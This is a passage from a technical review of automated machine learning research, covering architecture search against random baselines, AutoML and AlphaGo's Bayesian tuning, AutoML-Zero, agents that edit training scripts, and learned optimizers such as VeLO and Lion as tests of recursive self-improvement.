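The 3.12% error for AmoebaNet-A comes from Liu and colleagues, who retrained it in their own setup. NASNet-A also did slightly worse in that setup than in the table. GPU models differ too, so the compute figures are only roughly comparable. Search was better at finding small networks than at finding more accurate ones. The best hand-designed network with cutout had an error of 2.56% but used 26 million parameters, compared with 3.3 million for NASNet-A.

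The compute needed for a neural architecture search fell by a factor of about 50,000 in about 15 months, yet the pace of AI research did not visibly change. Amdahl's law explains why: when one part of a process gets faster, the overall speedup is limited by that part's share of the work. The search still only chose operations and connections within a cell, so the automated share of AI research barely changed.

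### Comparing search with chance

A faster search is useful only if it finds something that a random choice would not. Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, distinguished two baselines for checking this. Random sampling returns one randomly drawn architecture, so on average it performs like the average design in the search space. Random search draws many architectures, tests them and keeps the best. Lindauer and Hutter observed that many papers made neither comparison.

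The comparisons that did exist were often weak. Pham and colleagues had compared ENAS with a single random architecture for each task. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search a fairer test by stopping weaker architectures early. Their program trained many random architectures for one pass through the data, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this up to 300 passes. On the Penn Treebank, it evaluated more than 300 architectures in two GPU-days, the same amount of compute as DARTS. Its best cell had a perplexity of 56.4, compared with published results of 56.3 for ENAS and 55.7 for DARTS. On CIFAR-10, it had an error of 2.85%, between ENAS at 2.89% and DARTS at 2.76%.

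Li and Talwalkar combined random search with shared parameters and reached a perplexity of 55.5, better than DARTS. When they repeated the whole experiment with different random seeds, they got 56.5. That one-point difference between two runs of the same method is larger than most of the differences between methods. A hand-designed network had already reached 54.4, better than both runs. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers from leading conferences that had introduced new search methods, and found that none came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

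Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, tested eight methods, including ENAS and DARTS, on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random architectures from the same search space, and trained both groups the same way. This isolates the contribution of the search. If the random architectures average 97% accuracy and the searched ones 97.3%, the search added 0.3 percentage points.

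In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the searched architectures were worse than the random ones. Results ranged from a loss of 3.4% to a gain of 2.9%, and the average works out to a gain of about 0.14%. Only one of the eight methods beat random sampling on every dataset. Random sampling is a weak baseline because it doesn't choose the best of several candidates.

To find out why search methods struggled to beat random architectures, Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from the search space that DARTS uses. Their accuracies ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%. When the researchers replaced the available operations with a deliberately worse set, the average fell by only 0.18 points. Training methods mattered much more. The accuracy of the same kind of random architecture differed by over three points between the plainest and most elaborate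 training recipes, while the best search method had gained 0.69 points on CIFAR-10. One of eight random architectures trained with the most elaborate recipe reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record.

The candidates differ so little that their ranking depends partly on the random seed used in training. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice with different seeds, about a quarter of all pairs changed order. A search that trains each candidate only once therefore selects partly for lucky seeds.

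As with Eurisko's notation, much of the credit for the results belongs to the people who designed the search space. They built in so much knowledge that almost any network in the space was good, which made the search look successful but left little room to find better ones.

### What survives of the case for search

These results count most heavily against searches that use little compute, because Yang and colleagues only tested searches that took less than four GPU-days, and nearly all of those shared parameters between candidates. There is better evidence for searches that use more compute and train each candidate separately. Real and colleagues found that evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random search in repeated runs under the same conditions. Zoph and colleagues found that the best network from reinforcement learning in the NASNet search space was more than one percentage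 point more accurate than the best from random search, though they measured this after brief training. They also said that the gap was smaller than in the original 2016 work, and that random search was hard to beat.

By then, defenders of search also had a better test in NAS-Bench-101, a public table that lists the accuracy of every architecture in a fixed search space. Researchers can use it to compare methods without training anything and to see the best possible result. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that random search over 2,000 architectures in this table averaged 93.66%, against 94.18% for the best one available, and cites this as evidence of a large margin for improvement. The gap of about half a point is large compared with the 0.25-point spread between runs. But it is also the most that a perfect search could have added there, and it is much less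 than people gained by changing how they trained the networks.

Search seems to beat chance by between a few tenths of a point and one point on these benchmarks when it has enough compute to evaluate candidates properly, but most of that advantage disappears with less compute per candidate.

### EfficientNet and ResNet-RS

The best-known product of architecture search is EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers that Tan and Le introduced in 2019. The search produced only the smallest network, B0, using building blocks that people had developed for mobile phones. B0 was 77.1% accurate on ImageNet, about one point better than ResNet-50, a standard hand-designed network from 2015, and used about a tenth of the arithmetic.

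Tan and Le made larger versions using a rule they had worked out themselves. Each time the amount of computation roughly doubled, they made the network 1.2 times as deep and 1.1 times as wide, and fed it images with 1.15 times the resolution. The largest version, B7, reached 84.3% accuracy, matching a scaled-up AmoebaNet while using about an eighth as many parameters. EfficientNet became a standard choice in practice and a reference point in later measurements of algorithmic progress.

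*Revisiting ResNets* (Bello, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) came close to a controlled test of how much the search contributed. Training ResNet-200, a larger relative of ResNet-50, with up-to-date methods raised its ImageNet accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2% without any change to the architecture. Two small, previously published architectural changes brought it to 83.4%. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from training.

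ResNet-RS, a family of networks built with a better scaling rule, was about as accurate as the EfficientNets and trained 1.7 to 2.7 times as fast on Google's AI chips, even though it had more parameters and did more arithmetic. The EfficientNet search had rewarded networks for accuracy and for using few arithmetic operations, but it had not accounted for how much data a chip has to move through memory, which also affects speed.

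Search still contributed something. B0 remained a very efficient small network, and ResNet-RS competed with the larger EfficientNets, whose size came from the human-designed scaling rule. For large models, though, an older human design with better training was at least as useful as the searched one.

Search has also improved the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) started evolution from the standard transformer and found a version that translated as well as the original with 37.6% fewer parameters. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) widened the search by letting evolution edit the basic operations of the program that defines a transformer. Most of the benefit came from two simple changes, squaring the output of the activation function and adding a small filter to the part of the network that relates words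 to each other. At 500 million parameters, Primer matched a standard model with about a quarter of the training compute.

A fourfold saving is much larger than any gain in the CIFAR-10 results, and it shows that a wide search space can still contain useful changes. But it is a one-time gain. People can now add the two changes to any transformer by hand, and the search that found them is no better at finding a third.

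### Architecture search in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still work on architecture search, and random search remains a serious competitor. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, a survey from June 2026, describes random search as often matching or beating more structured methods on the same budget, and recommends it as a baseline and as a way to start more sophisticated searches. Random search does well, according to the survey, because accuracy usually depends on only a few of the settings. That is a good argument against grid search, which wastes most of its trials by testing every combination of a few fixed values, but a weaker one against evolution or DARTS.

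Interest in self-improvement has largely moved away from architecture search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides today's self-improving agents into those that update a model's parameters and those that change what surrounds the model, such as its prompts, memory and tools, and neither group redesigns the network.

### Why better architectures did not make a better controller

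The 2016 search was closer to recursive self-improvement than its successors. Its controller, an LSTM with two layers of 35 units, designed a cell that beat the LSTM at modelling text. Zoph and Le released that cell in TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks, so anyone could have used it to build the next controller. But the controllers for NASNet in 2017 and ENAS in 2018 were both LSTMs with 100 units.

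Upgrading the controller with the networks it found would probably have made little difference. The controller only had to learn which of a few dozen choices tended to go with high accuracy, and a tiny LSTM could already do that. The search was limited by the compute needed to train candidates and the noise in their results, and a better cell for modelling text would not have improved either. The image networks were even less relevant, because recognising photographs doesn't help with designing networks. Evolutionary search and DARTS had no controller to upgrade.

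Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of self-improving robots, that a fixed procedure can keep producing better versions of a system without recursion. In architecture search, the controller improved during a run as it learned which choices worked well. But each new project started with an untrained controller, or none, and a search space that people had redesigned.

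Feedback could occur by one indirect route, since a more efficient architecture reduces the compute needed for experiments, including those in the next search. This effect was small because searches already used tiny networks and short training runs to save compute. The large reductions came from searching for cells, sharing parameters and mixing operations. People devised all of these methods, which together cut the compute needed for a search by a factor of tens of thousands.

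## AutoML: automated tuning and the search for learning algorithms

Architecture search automates one decision in building an AI system, the layout of the network. Automated machine learning (AutoML) also covers other decisions, such as which learning algorithm to use, how to prepare the data and how to set the hyperparameters. Hyperparameter tuning was automated first because it is tedious and every trial ends with a clear score.

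### How software picks the next trial

A full grid search over five values for each of six settings takes 15,625 trials. Random search can stop at any point, but neither method uses the results of earlier trials to choose later ones.

Bayesian optimization does learn from them. It starts with a few trials at arbitrary settings and fits a statistical model to the scores, usually a Gaussian process. For any untried settings, this model gives a predicted score and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is, which grows with distance from past trials. The program then looks for the settings with the highest expected improvement,

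EI(θ) = E[max(*f*(θ) − *f*\*, 0)],

where θ is a set of hyperparameter values, *f*(θ) is its unknown score and *f*\* is usually the best score so far. It runs a trial there, adds the result to its data, refits the model and repeats.

Suppose the best score so far is 55. The model predicts 56 for candidate A, give or take 1, and 54 for candidate B, give or take 6. The expected improvement is about 1.1 for A and about 1.9 for B. The program tries B because, although B will probably score below 55, it has a real chance of scoring far higher.

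Hyperband saves compute by ending bad trials early, as Li and Talwalkar did with random architectures. For example, it might train 81 random candidates for one pass through the data, the best 27 for three passes, the best nine for nine, the best three for 27 and the best one for 81. That takes at most 405 passes, compared with 6,561 for training all 81 fully. This approach can discard a candidate that improves slowly at first, so Hyperband also runs versions with fewer candidates and longer first rounds. In *Hyperband*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) measured speed-ups of more than ten times over popular Bayesian methods on a variety of problems.

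Early stopping is easy to combine with learning from past trials. *Hyperparameter optimization in deep multi-target prediction* (2022) describes a version in which Hyperband sets how many candidates to start and Bayesian optimization chooses which ones.

### Choosing the algorithm as well

A tuning program can also treat the choice of algorithm as one more setting. *Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) did this for WEKA, a standard collection of machine learning software. Its search space covered 27 basic classification algorithms, 12 ways of combining or modifying them, methods for selecting the useful columns of the data, and each classifier's hyperparameters. On 21 datasets, it often produced much better classifiers than standard methods of choosing and tuning an algorithm.

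Auto-sklearn did a similar job for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. *Auto-Sklearn 2.0* (2020) compared the second version with the first on 39 datasets, and the new version did substantially better in 10 minutes than the old one did in an hour. Part of the redesign was a step towards self-improvement, because the team used experience from other datasets to automate the choice of the AutoML system's own settings, such as how to divide its time among candidates. But people devised this method, and the system could not produce a third version by itself.

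The longest-lasting success may be nnU-Net, a program from 2018 that configures itself to outline organs and tumours in medical scans. It measures properties of a new dataset, such as the size and spacing of the images, and sets up the data preparation, network and training mostly by rules its developers wrote in advance. *nnU-Net Revisited* (2024) reports that most later methods failed to beat the original program, and attributes their apparent progress to careless validation. Some of nnU-Net's developers ran this comparison, so they had a stake in the result. Still, the program remained hard to beat after six years, which is good evidence that automatic configuration works. But it was a one-time gain for medical imaging, and the field then struggled to build on it.

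### Tuning AlphaGo

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, is a well-documented case of one AI method improving another. It chose moves by searching through possible continuations. It judged positions using a neural network called the value network, which estimated who was winning, and rollouts, which were fast simulated games played from the position to the end. The search had many hyperparameters, including how much weight to give each method.

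*Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team first varied one setting at a time. They played 1,000 games for each value, which took 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs. Testing five values for each of six settings would have taken 8.3 days, and testing every combination about 12 years.

With Bayesian optimization they played only 50 games per candidate, against a fixed version of AlphaGo. A win rate from *N* games has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), about seven percentage points for 50 games between evenly matched players. They gave the Gaussian process this figure with every result to keep lucky streaks from skewing its estimates. Each task had three to ten settings, and a few hundred candidates were enough to tune them. Testing 300 candidates would take 15,000 games, half as many as the one-at-a-time search. The program could also explore combinations,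 which mattered because the settings interacted and some of the best combinations could not be found by adjusting one or two at a time.

In two rounds of design before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, tuning raised its win rate against an untuned version from 50% to 63.2% in the first round and 64.4% in the second. These are gains of 94 and 103 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Tuning how AlphaGo spread its thinking time over a game gave it a 66.5% win rate against a version that spent 30 seconds on every move. AlphaGo used these tuned settings in the match.

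People still shaped the search. The team wanted the weight on rollouts to vary during the game, so they wrote a formula with one parameter for the weight at move 0 and another for its rate of change. The two parameters depended on each other so strongly that they were difficult to tune together. A plot showed that the good combinations all gave about the same weight near move 150, so the team rewrote the formula around that move, which removed the dependence. Lenat had rescued Eurisko in a similar way, by changing the notation.

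Chen and colleagues wrote that the improvements from all these tasks compounded, meaning that each new version started from the settings of the one before, so the gains added up. Tuning the very fast versions of AlphaGo came closer to real feedback, because the program's networks learned from games those versions played. Better fast players produced better training data, which improved the networks for the next version. Tuning improved four successive fast players by 300, 285, 145 and 129 Elo points. The decline is consistent with a feedback factor below 1 but isn't a measurement of it, since each gain also depends on how badly the old settings suited the new version.

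The tuning could have compounded only if a stronger AlphaGo were also a better tuner. But the tuner was a separate statistical program that used no knowledge of Go and ran the same way however strong AlphaGo was. Luo and colleagues require two links for recursion. What a system retains from earlier improvements must make its next revision better, and the part that does the revising must use those gains to improve itself. AlphaGo's development had something like the first link, because the team studied which settings mattered most and concentrated on those in later versions. However, the team held that knowledge rather than the system, and the second link was missing.

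The tuning influenced the design. As AlphaGo developed, the optimizer put more and more weight on the value network, and the team eventually dropped rollouts. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that Bayesian optimization also set the hyperparameters of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, and that AlphaZero reused them unchanged.

### Evolving whole learning algorithms

Tuning can only adjust an algorithm that someone has already written. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for the algorithm itself, starting from empty programs. Each candidate had three functions: Setup prepared the memory, Predict produced an answer for an example, and Learn changed the memory using the right answer. Each function was a list of instructions drawn from 65 operations of roughly high-school mathematics, such as adding, taking a sine or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The operations did not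 include derivatives, so any program that learned by following a gradient had to compute the gradient from the operations available.

The search used the same evolutionary method that had produced AmoebaNet, but good candidates were far rarer than in architecture search. Even on simple linear problems, only about one random program in ten million matched a standard hand-written method. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on these problems, and its advantage grew as problems got harder.

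The best-known result is that evolution rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each parameter in a neural network should change. The researchers generated training data with small random networks and evolved programs to predict those networks' outputs. With only one network to imitate, the search produced a program with that network's parameters written into it. When the programs had to imitate a hundred different networks, they could succeed only by learning the parameters from examples, and the search found code that did this. The researchers had made the search easier by fixing the program's length and allowing only the operations that such a network needs.

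They removed those restrictions for the main experiment, in which programs learned to tell apart two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and ships. To save compute, the search used images compressed from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. It ran on 10,000 processor cores. The paper's general settings give a run time of five days, which is about 137 years of work for a single core. At the reported speed of at least 2,000 programs per second per core, the search would have tested on the order of ten trillion programs.

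On full-size images, the best program was 84.06% accurate. A simple two-layer neural network reached 82.22% after tuning with as much compute as the search had used, and logistic regression, a basic statistical method, reached 77.65%. The search had rediscovered several techniques already in use, including adding noise to the input, scaling every gradient to the same length, and combining the parameters from all the steps of training. Removing the last of these reduced accuracy the most, by about four points. Evolution also adapted to the amount of training. With only ten passes through the data, all 30 runs produced programs that shrank the learning steps over time, compared with 3 of 30 runs that had a hundred passes.

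These are impressive rediscoveries on very small problems. The search space could not express convolution, then the basis of image recognition, and a program had to find each layer of a deeper network separately. People also had to interpret the winning code. In one program, the size of the learning steps came from a quantity that happened to have a suitable value on the small images, and performance collapsed on larger ones until someone replaced that quantity with a tunable constant.

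Real and colleagues cited Lenat's work as an early search for programs that improve themselves, and said they had deliberately dropped the self-improvement requirement. Their mutations were random, so no discovery could make the search better at finding the next one. Later researchers kept the evolutionary method but narrowed the search to one part of the algorithm, the optimizer, and found Lion.

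### Agents that edit the training script

Language models offered an alternative to random mutation, because a model trained on the research literature can propose changes that are likely to work. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch. According to his description, reprinted by Garry's List, a person writes instructions in plain text, and an agent edits about 630 lines of code that train a small language model. The agent trains the model for five minutes, keeps or discards the change according to the score, and starts again.

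Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together they cut the time to train a somewhat larger model by 11%. Karpathy said on Hacker News that a second round had reduced the time to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 1.8 hours to 1.65, a further 8%. In that round the agent added new components to the network as well as adjusting its settings. Karpathy had told it to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a project in which people compete to train a small model quickly, so those people deserve part of the credit.

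Ordinary tuning software can work on the same script. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, gave each method 24 hours of training time on one GPU and repeated every run three times. Some methods could change only 14 settings, while others could rewrite the code. They measured how well the model predicts text in bits per byte, where lower is better. The starting script scored about 0.991.

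| Method | Best score | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing the code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

TPE, published in 2011, compares the settings of good and bad trials and picks new ones that resemble the good. CMA-ES samples a group of settings and moves the next group towards those that score well. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the language models fell short of the best classical methods. For Claude, the gap to TPE is a tenth of the spread between runs, so it is fairer to call the two tied. But Claude's computing time did not count against its budget, so even calling it a tie may favour Claude.

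The best result came from a search run by CMA-ES in which Claude could see the algorithm's internal state and replace its proposal on 30% of trials. Giving a smaller model control of 80% of the trials made the results worse than CMA-ES alone. Classical software kept better track of past trials, while the language models contributed knowledge about networks and hardware. In one trial, a model rounded a batch size of 61 to 64, which suits a GPU better.

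Tuning 14 settings is also the kind of task that favours classical methods. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analysed 10,469 experiments in which two agents, running Claude and Gemini models, built detectors for car crashes in dashcam video. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random configurations trained from scratch. After 500, the agents had reached only 0.990. Li attributes 94% of the variation in scores to the choice of architecture and only 6% to tuning within one. Much of that 94% came from the choice between networks that people had already trained, some of which suited video badly.

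Stronger models have since made much more progress. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs in which 18 models tried to improve the optimizer in a contest where people hold the record. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, Claude Opus 4.8 closed 39%, and Claude Fable 5 closed 82%. Fable 5 took nearly nine days and had closed about 41% of the gap after the first day.

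Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (*The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?*, 2026) gave agents six tasks in analysing satellite and aerial images, with 12 hours and four GPUs for each. The agents' models beat the best published results on all six. In 14 runs with GPT-6 Astra, the agent typically made half of its total improvement in the first 0.8 hours.

Inventing a new method is harder for frontier models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which they had to match a recent human-designed training technique without having seen it. Their best attempts achieved 15% of its gain.

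In all these cases, the agent improves a separate model. The one that autoresearch trains has about 50 million parameters and could not do research, so after a night of successful edits the agent is no better at the next night's work. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about research agents generally: their products become more efficient, but the research process does not. Zhao and colleagues expect their image models to keep improving as agents do, so the improvement has to come from whoever builds the next agent. The gains would feed back if a laboratory used such agents to speed up the training of their successors, or if the agents could edit themselves.

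## Learned optimizers

An optimizer could in principle help build its own successor, unlike the models that research agents tune. Training a neural network requires an optimizer, which can itself be a neural network. If it trains networks better than a hand-written rule does, it should also be able to train a better optimizer, which could then train the next. Researchers at Google tried this between 2020 and 2022.

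### A network in place of a formula

Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, changes each parameter by the rule

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α*g*ₜ,

where θₜ is the parameter's value at step *t*, *g*ₜ is the gradient (how fast the error rises as the parameter grows) and α is the learning rate, a number that someone has to choose. If the parameter is 0.5, the gradient 2 and the learning rate 0.01, the new value is 0.48. Adam, the standard choice for most of the past decade, also keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so parameters with large gradients and parameters with small ones move by similar amounts. A common variant, AdamW, also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step.

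A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a network *u*:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + *u*(*g*ₜ, *h*ₜ; φ).

Here *h*ₜ is the network's memory of earlier gradients and φ is its own parameters, which are learned in training. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) used an LSTM with two layers of 20 units. A network that took in all the gradients at once would have been enormous, so they ran a separate copy of the LSTM for each parameter of the model being trained. The copies shared φ but kept separate memories. This design also lets the same optimizer train a model of any size.

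### Why the outer loop is hard

Finding a good φ takes two loops. In the inner loop, the optimizer trains an ordinary network for *N* steps. The outer loop measures the result, usually by the network's error, and adjusts φ to improve the next inner run. Each outer step therefore requires one or more inner training runs, or at least a large part of one.

The outer loop is also unstable. A small change to φ alters the first update, which alters the next gradient, and so on for thousands of steps, so two nearly identical optimizers can produce very different trained models. Gradients for φ tend to explode or vanish when backpropagated through all those steps. Researchers can backpropagate through fewer steps at a time, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did with 20, but this favours optimizers that make quick early progress over ones that finish well.

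The Google team instead used evolution strategies, which estimate the gradient by trial:

*ĝ* = (1/(2σ²*P*)) Σᵢ εᵢ [*L*(φ + εᵢ) − *L*(φ − εᵢ)].

Each εᵢ is a random nudge to φ with typical size σ, *P* is the number of nudges, and *L* is the error that the outer loop is meant to reduce. If nudging φ one way gives lower error than nudging it the other way, φ moves in the first direction. Averaging over many nudges smooths out the jumps, but every nudge needs two inner runs. With runs of 10,000 steps, one noisy estimate on one task takes 20,000 training steps.

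Training a learned optimizer takes too much compute to justify for a single model. The training is worthwhile only if the optimizer works on many networks that it was not trained on.

### From digits to 4,000 TPU-months

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained their LSTM to optimize a network with one hidden layer of 20 units that recognised handwritten digits. In runs of 100 steps it beat Adam and three other standard optimizers, each with a tuned learning rate. It still beat them when the network had twice as many units or a second layer, but it failed with a different common activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017) reports that the error under this optimizer climbed sharply when training went far beyond 200 steps.

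Later optimizers improved by training on more varied tasks. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) describes one that beat existing methods on most of its test tasks, though a version trained to reduce training error did poorly on new data. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), in *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, assembled about 6,000 small tasks. Their optimizer outperformed every standard optimizer with a single fixed setting, as well as Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task. It needed more than five times as much memory per parameter as Adam.

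The largest attempt was VeLO, short for versatile learned optimizer. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (*VeLO*, 2022) trained it for about four weeks on between 1,000 and 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, using roughly 4,000 TPU-months in total. VeLO has two levels to reduce the computation needed to run it. An LSTM with 512 units takes in summary statistics for a whole block of parameters, along with the current error and the fraction of training completed. It generates the parameters of a much smaller network, with two layers of four units, which calculates each individual update. Most of the computation therefore happens once per block.

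VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small test tasks. It was more than four times as fast on about half of them and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. It also beat NAdamW, a relative of Adam, on more than 85% of the tasks, even when NAdamW used the best of 1,000 settings tried on each task. VeLO's only setting was the planned number of training steps.

The paper reports that VeLO performed poorly in settings far from those it was trained on. It underperformed on models above about 500 million parameters and was unstable when training a language model with eight billion parameters. Its results worsened as runs approached 200,000 steps, and it did poorly when resuming training that had already finished. In a simulated robot task, one version of the training left the robot standing still.

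Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) estimate in *Celo2* that training VeLO took about ten times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. If VeLO had cut the computation needed to train such models by a quarter, it would have taken 40 training runs to save as much as VeLO's own training used. But GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so the runs on which VeLO might have saved the most involved models far larger than it could handle.

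### VeLO on someone else's benchmark

The original paper's tests on larger models mostly compared VeLO with Adam. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, who were not involved in building VeLO, compared it with five hand-designed optimizers at their default settings. They used four tasks from a benchmark by MLCommons, an industry consortium: classifying photographs, predicting clicks on advertisements, reconstructing medical scans and predicting properties of molecules. Each task had one target for error on the training data and another for performance on validation data, which is held back from training. Each optimizer's score depended on how quickly it reached the targets, with 1 for being fastest on every task.

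| Optimizer | Training targets reached (of 4) | Training score | Validation targets reached (of 4) | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 4 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 2 | 0.36 | 2 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 1 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.00 |
| VeLO, given the full number of steps | 1 | 0.19 | 3 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, given 75% of the steps | 1 | 0.16 | 3 | 0.74 |

The other two, both older forms of gradient descent with momentum, reached no target in time. Adam was the fastest to every training target. With its full number of steps, VeLO reached only the training target for molecules, in 13,215 seconds against Adam's 9,277. VeLO's results also depended on its one setting, the number of steps. Given 75% of the steps, it reached the training target for advertisements but missed the one for molecules. Rezk and colleagues concluded that VeLO needed tuning after all, did not reliably find better solutions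 and was not faster at reducing training error. They doubted that it had been worth the investment.

VeLO did better on validation data than that verdict suggests. On photographs, it reached 72.9% accuracy on the validation images, against 71.4% for NAdamW and 69.9% for Adam. Rezk and colleagues suspect this was a side effect of VeLO's slower steps, which meant it trained less within the time limit and had less chance to overfit, or fit quirks of the training images. Whatever the cause, validation accuracy matters to people who use a model. But the test was small, with only four tasks and untuned rivals, and it did not show the sizeable speed-ups reported in the original paper.

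### Optimizers that trained each other

In 2020 Metz and colleagues used their finished learned optimizer, which Adam had trained, to train new ones from random starting values, much as a compiler can compile its own source code. For 10,000 outer steps the new optimizers improved about as fast as they would have under Adam. After that they got worse, probably because the optimizer training them had never been trained on runs longer than that.

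The following year the team removed Adam altogether. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) started with ten learned optimizers with random parameters and had randomly chosen members of this population train the others. About every three hours, the program compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the parameters of the better one, along with the optimizer that had been training it. Half the time it then swapped in a different trainer from the population, and one time in ten it changed how many steps of an inner run each estimate covered. The experiment ran for ten days on 500,000 processor cores.

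At first the optimizers learned slowly or diverged (the error grew instead of shrinking), because random networks were training other random networks. After some days they matched Adam with its learning rate fixed across all tasks. The outer training sped up as the optimizers running it improved, and by the end the population beat Adam even when Adam's learning rate was tuned separately for each task.

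This is a clearer case of a feedback regime than anything in Eurisko or architecture search. Both links that Luo and colleagues require for recursion were present, because the component that made the improvements was also the one that improved. The paper doesn't give the rates needed to calculate *f*, but an accelerating curve implies that *f* was above 1 for part of the run.

However, the loop started from useless optimizers, so much of that acceleration went into reaching a level that a hand-written formula provides from the start. The paper also reports no matching run with Adam in the outer loop, so it is unclear whether self-training ever outperformed training with Adam. The final win over tuned Adam was on the kinds of task that the population had trained on.

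The acceleration also could not have lasted. The loop could only find better values for φ, because people had fixed the network's design, the set of tasks and the selection procedure. Error on a fixed set of tasks can only fall so far, so progress would have had to flatten as the optimizers approached the best their design allowed. The paper reports no plateau and ends with the population ahead of tuned Adam, so it doesn't show how much better the optimizers could have become.

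To keep the loop going, each generation would have needed a better design, trained by the previous one. The team tested one step of this with VeLO in 2022, using about 4,000 machines. When VeLO trained a fresh copy of its own design, the error fell at first but diverged after about 500 steps. When VeLO trained the simpler design from 2020, training kept making progress for the three days of the test. Metz and colleagues wrote that "the goal of self-improving optimizers is currently out of reach".

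So VeLO could train its predecessor's design but not its own. The changes that made it a better optimizer also made it harder to train, and the difficulty grew more than its ability did. Burtsev's ratio has a term for the rate at which further progress gets harder, and here that term outweighed the gain in ability within one generation. The team attributed the failure to the task being too unlike the networks VeLO had been trained on. Including more optimizer training among those tasks might have helped, but each round took 4,000 TPU-months, more compute than most groups had.

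### Lion, a rule that fits in a few lines

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, also searched automatically for an optimizer, but looked for a short program instead of a network. They adapted AutoML-Zero's evolutionary method. Candidates could combine 45 common mathematical functions in any order. Good programs were rare, and the best of two million random ones was much worse than AdamW, so they started the evolution from AdamW.

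Testing a candidate program meant training a small model with it, which took up to 20 minutes on one chip. Each search produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but about nine in ten did the same thing as an earlier one and needed no test. The whole effort used about 3,000 TPU-days, a fortieth of VeLO's total. Half of the searches began to overfit early, finding programs that did better and better on the small models but worse on larger ones. The team therefore re-tested promising programs on models 10 and then 100 times larger.

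The winning program contained an arcsine, a hyperbolic cosine and some other clutter. People removed what made no difference and rearranged the rest into Lion:

*u* = sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*)
*m* ← 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*
θ ← θ − α(*u* + λθ)

Here *m* is a running average of past gradients, and λ sets how strongly parameters shrink towards zero. Suppose *m* is −0.1 and the new gradient is 2. Then 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 2 = 0.11, which is positive, so *u* is 1 and the parameter moves down by α (plus the shrinkage). A gradient of 200 would move it by the same amount. Lion uses less memory than Adam because it stores one running average per parameter instead of two, and each step is 2–15% faster.

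Lion raised the accuracy of some image classifiers by up to two percentage points. It cut the computation for pre-training others by up to a factor of five, and for training image generators by up to a factor of 2.3. Google adopted it for the model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. The gains were smallest for language models, where they would have mattered most. When Chen and colleagues trained models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters on a very large text collection, they observed no difference in how well the models predicted text, though those trained with Lion did slightly better on tests afterwards. Lion's advantage also shrank with small batches of data.

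*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that found sign-based updates, which suggests that Lion's central idea is sound. The search evaluated candidates on runs of only 500 steps.

People can read Lion's update rule, check it and type it into their own code, whereas a learned optimizer like VeLO is a file of numbers whose behaviour they have to work out by experiment. But a readable rule like Lion lacks the closed loop in which an optimizer helps train its successor. The search that found Lion mutated code at random, as AutoML-Zero did, so Lion could at most reduce the compute needed for the test runs or give the next search a better starting point.

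### Learning rules for reinforcement learning

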